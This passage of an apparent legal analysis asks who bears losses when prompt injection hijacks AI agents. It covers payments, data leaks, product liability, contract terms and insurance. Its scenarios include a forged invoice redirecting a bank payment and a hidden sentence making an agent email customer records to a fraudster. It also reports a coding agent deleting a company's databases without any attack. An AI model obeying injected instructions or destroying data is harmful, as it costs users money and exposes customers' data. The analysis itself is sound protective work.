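British consumers have no equivalent yet. *Product liability*, a consultation opened on 8 October 2026 by the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, proposes extending liability without fault to software, AI systems and destroyed data. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. For now, a British consumer might rely on the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which provides a remedy when digital content from a trader damages a consumer's other digital content and reasonable care would have prevented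 the damage. It is unclear whether a cloud-based agent is digital content or a service.

### The payment to an attacker

In the second case, a consumer gives an agent the login to a bank account and asks it to pay a plumber's invoice for $1,500. An injection in the invoice makes the agent send the money to a fraudster's account. Whether the bank must refund it depends largely on whether the consumer authorised the payment.

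In the United States, Regulation E governs electronic payments from consumers' accounts. Under the definition reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. A payment does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who initiated it the password or other means of access, unless the consumer had told the bank that this person's permission had ended.

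*Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the official commentary from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), makes a consumer fully liable when a relative or colleague who has the password exceeds the consumer's permission. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a note by the law firm Goodwin, applies the same rule to an AI agent that has the consumer's credentials. But the commentary also treats a payment as unauthorised if somebody obtained the means of access by fraud. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* add that consumers whom a fraudster tricks into sharing a password have not "furnished" it.

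These rules do not clearly cover the plumber's invoice. The consumer willingly gave the agent the password, and the fraudster steered the agent without ever obtaining the password. Liability therefore depends largely on who initiated the payment. The agent cannot have initiated it, because the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation.

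If the agent was only the consumer's tool, the consumer initiated the payment and bears the loss. If the product maker initiated it, the consumer still bears the loss, because they had given that company their password. If the fraudster initiated it through the agent, the payment was unauthorised. This last reading describes the events best, since neither the consumer nor the product maker chose the fraudster's account. But the exception for shared passwords favours the bank, and a court could well apply it.

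The consumer's loss depends heavily on whether the payment was authorised. For unauthorised transfers, eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits the loss to $50 if the consumer promptly reports a lost or stolen means of access, and generally to $500 if the report is late. Banks cannot raise these limits because a consumer was careless, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues FAQs on Electronic Fund Transfers*. If the payment was authorised, the consumer loses the full $1,500. The CBA, a trade association for American banks, has acknowledged uncertainty about how the rules apply to agents.

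Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and using the right password does not by itself prove consent. The UK has kept the same basic rule.

| | If the payment was unauthorised | If the payment was authorised |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The consumer usually loses at most $50 or $500, depending on when they report it | The consumer bears the loss |
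| EU | The bank refunds it, but the consumer may lose up to €50, or everything after gross negligence | The consumer usually bears the loss |
| UK | The bank refunds it, but the consumer may lose up to £35, or everything after gross negligence | The bank must usually refund up to £85,000 if a fraudster deceived the consumer into making a domestic bank transfer |

For most online payments, EU banks must have the payer confirm the specific amount and recipient. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* points out that the authentication rules can block an agent's payment altogether. These rules also affect who bears the loss. If the consumer confirms the fraudster's account in the banking app, the payment probably counts as authorised, even though the agent supplied the account number. If the agent can confirm payments alone, the consumer never consented to that recipient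 and has a stronger claim to a refund. The bank might argue that giving the agent the login was grossly negligent, which courts have yet to settle.

The EU has agreed on a replacement for these rules. Under the compromise text, a bank's failure to monitor payments would affect who receives a refund, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expected that banks would have to comply from the first half of 2028.

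The UK's refund scheme for deceived consumers, in force since October 2024, would cover somebody who typed in the fraudster's account number from a forged invoice. It is less clear that it would cover somebody whose agent did so. A bank could argue that the consumer authorised the payment by delegating it, and that the fraudster deceived only the agent. The consumer would then fall outside both columns of the table. It would be odd to refund people who read the forged invoice themselves and not those whose agent read it, but the scheme's designers had human victims in mind.

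### The leaked customer records

Suppose the accounts clerk's employer also sells to the public in the EU and keeps a file in its shared folder with the names, addresses and orders of 4,000 customers. The grey sentence in the seventh invoice makes the agent email that file to the fraudster.

Product liability law does not help here, because only individuals can claim under the EU directive and it treats a leak as separate from the destruction of data. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The employer is the controller, because it decides why and how to use the customers' data. The product maker is usually a processor, which handles the data on the employer's behalf. Article 32 requires both to take security measures appropriate to the risk, given the available technology and its cost.

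That duty is settled, but it does not require a controller to prevent every leak. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, held in case C-687/21 that a wrongful disclosure does not in itself prove that a controller's security was inadequate. The controller must still prove that its measures were appropriate. An employer that let an invoice agent open the customer file and email anybody would find this hard, because so much official guidance recommends limiting an agent's access. An employer whose data left through a flaw like EchoLeak would have a stronger case, since no setting of its own could have stopped the theft.

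The employer has to report a serious leak to the regulator, and regulators will normally start with the controller. The newsletter secureagentics argues that organisations mostly cannot shift the blame to their suppliers, which is largely right about regulators but too strong about compensation. Customers can also claim from a processor that breached its own security duty, and a controller that has paid them in full can recover the processor's share. Customers have to show actual harm, which can include distress or losing control of their data, but not a purely hypothetical risk of misuse.

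The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, puts duties directly on product makers. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. From 11 December 2027, they must also release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, choose secure default settings and supply security updates. If these duties had applied when Anthropic released Cowork, the company would have found it difficult to justify an upload route it had known about since October.

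It is an open question whether a model's general tendency to obey injected text is a "known exploitable vulnerability". If it is, no current agent could legally be sold, so regulators will more likely apply the phrase to specific flaws that a company can fix. The Act covers installed software and the remote services it depends on, but generally not a service that runs only on a website, so the same agent could be covered as a desktop app but not in a browser. The Act does not compensate victims directly, but if a breach of its safety requirements led to the kind of damage they were meant to prevent, a court could presume the product was defective under the product liability directive.

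### What contracts can change

Suppliers try to settle many of these questions in their terms. The secureagentics newsletter reports that Anthropic's commercial terms leave customers to decide whether the output suits their purpose. Customers must also indemnify Anthropic, which means covering its costs if somebody else makes a claim over their use of the output. The newsletter describes OpenAI's terms as comparable. OpenAI's general terms of December 2024 also capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Cowork's help page makes users responsible for everything Claude does.

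Courts usually enforce such terms between companies, so the clerk's employer might have to compensate its customers without being able to recover much from the supplier. Its contract with the supplier cannot take away the customers' rights under the GDPR, because the customers never signed it.

Consumers have more protection. It is settled that a manufacturer cannot use its terms to exclude or cap liability under the product liability directive, and that American banks cannot use theirs to remove the protections of Regulation E. EU and UK law also lets consumers challenge unfair terms generally. On a plausible reading, a court could refuse to enforce a term that made a consumer responsible for an attack through a flaw the supplier had known about for months. A consumer who lost money but no data or property might have only this argument, because the directive does not cover purely financial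 losses.

A company that deploys an AI system also cannot easily blame the system as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. This was a single case and nobody had attacked the chatbot, so it does not establish who would pay if an agent were hijacked.

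A draft statement on English law takes a similar view. According to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, an employer cannot be vicariously liable for an AI system's wrongs, as it can be for an employee's, because the system is not a legal person. But the employer could be liable if an employee used the system negligently at work. For the leaked records, customers would have to show that the clerk was careless, or that the employer was careless in setting up the agent.

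### Court rulings and insurance

The known rulings on prompt injection in 2026 concern people who planted the instructions. In August, a court in Connecticut sanctioned a man who had hidden instructions in his filings, according to OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird explains that he hoped any AI tool the court used would accept arguments the court had already rejected, but the court did not use AI. Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking* describes a Brazilian labour court's sanctions ruling from May. Neither case decided who compensates the victim of a successful attack.

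New legislation is unlikely to fill the gap soon. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). In the United States, a claim under existing laws is one of the main near-term routes to compensation, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). One of those laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent. Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that no court has considered how to establish intent when a program rather than a person causes the intrusion.

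The clerk's employer might find that its insurance does not cover the loss. Many companies have relied on policies that covered AI losses only because the policies did not mention AI. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are adding exclusions and narrower definitions to cyber and technology policies, which could leave some losses that no policy fully covers. Compass IT Compliance's *Old Policies, New Technology* reports that a standard exclusion for general liability policies, available since January 2026, removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI.

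Insurers do not seem to commonly exclude prompt injection by name. The insurer At-Bay's *2026 Guide to AI Risk* (2026) lists it among the new risks that AI tools bring to a business. But an insurer could still refuse a claim on other grounds. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that agents are forcing insurers to reconsider what counts as a hack. In the clerk's case, nobody broke into the company's systems, and the agent had permission to send the email. If the policy covers only unauthorised access, the insurer could argue that there was none.

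The employer may also have to prove that an attacker was involved, because a policy against cybercrime might cover a deletion caused by an injection but not one the agent made by mistake. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes how a coding agent deleted the databases of a company called PocketOS in April 2026 without any attack. The two kinds of deletion can look identical afterwards unless the product maker kept a log of what the agent had read.
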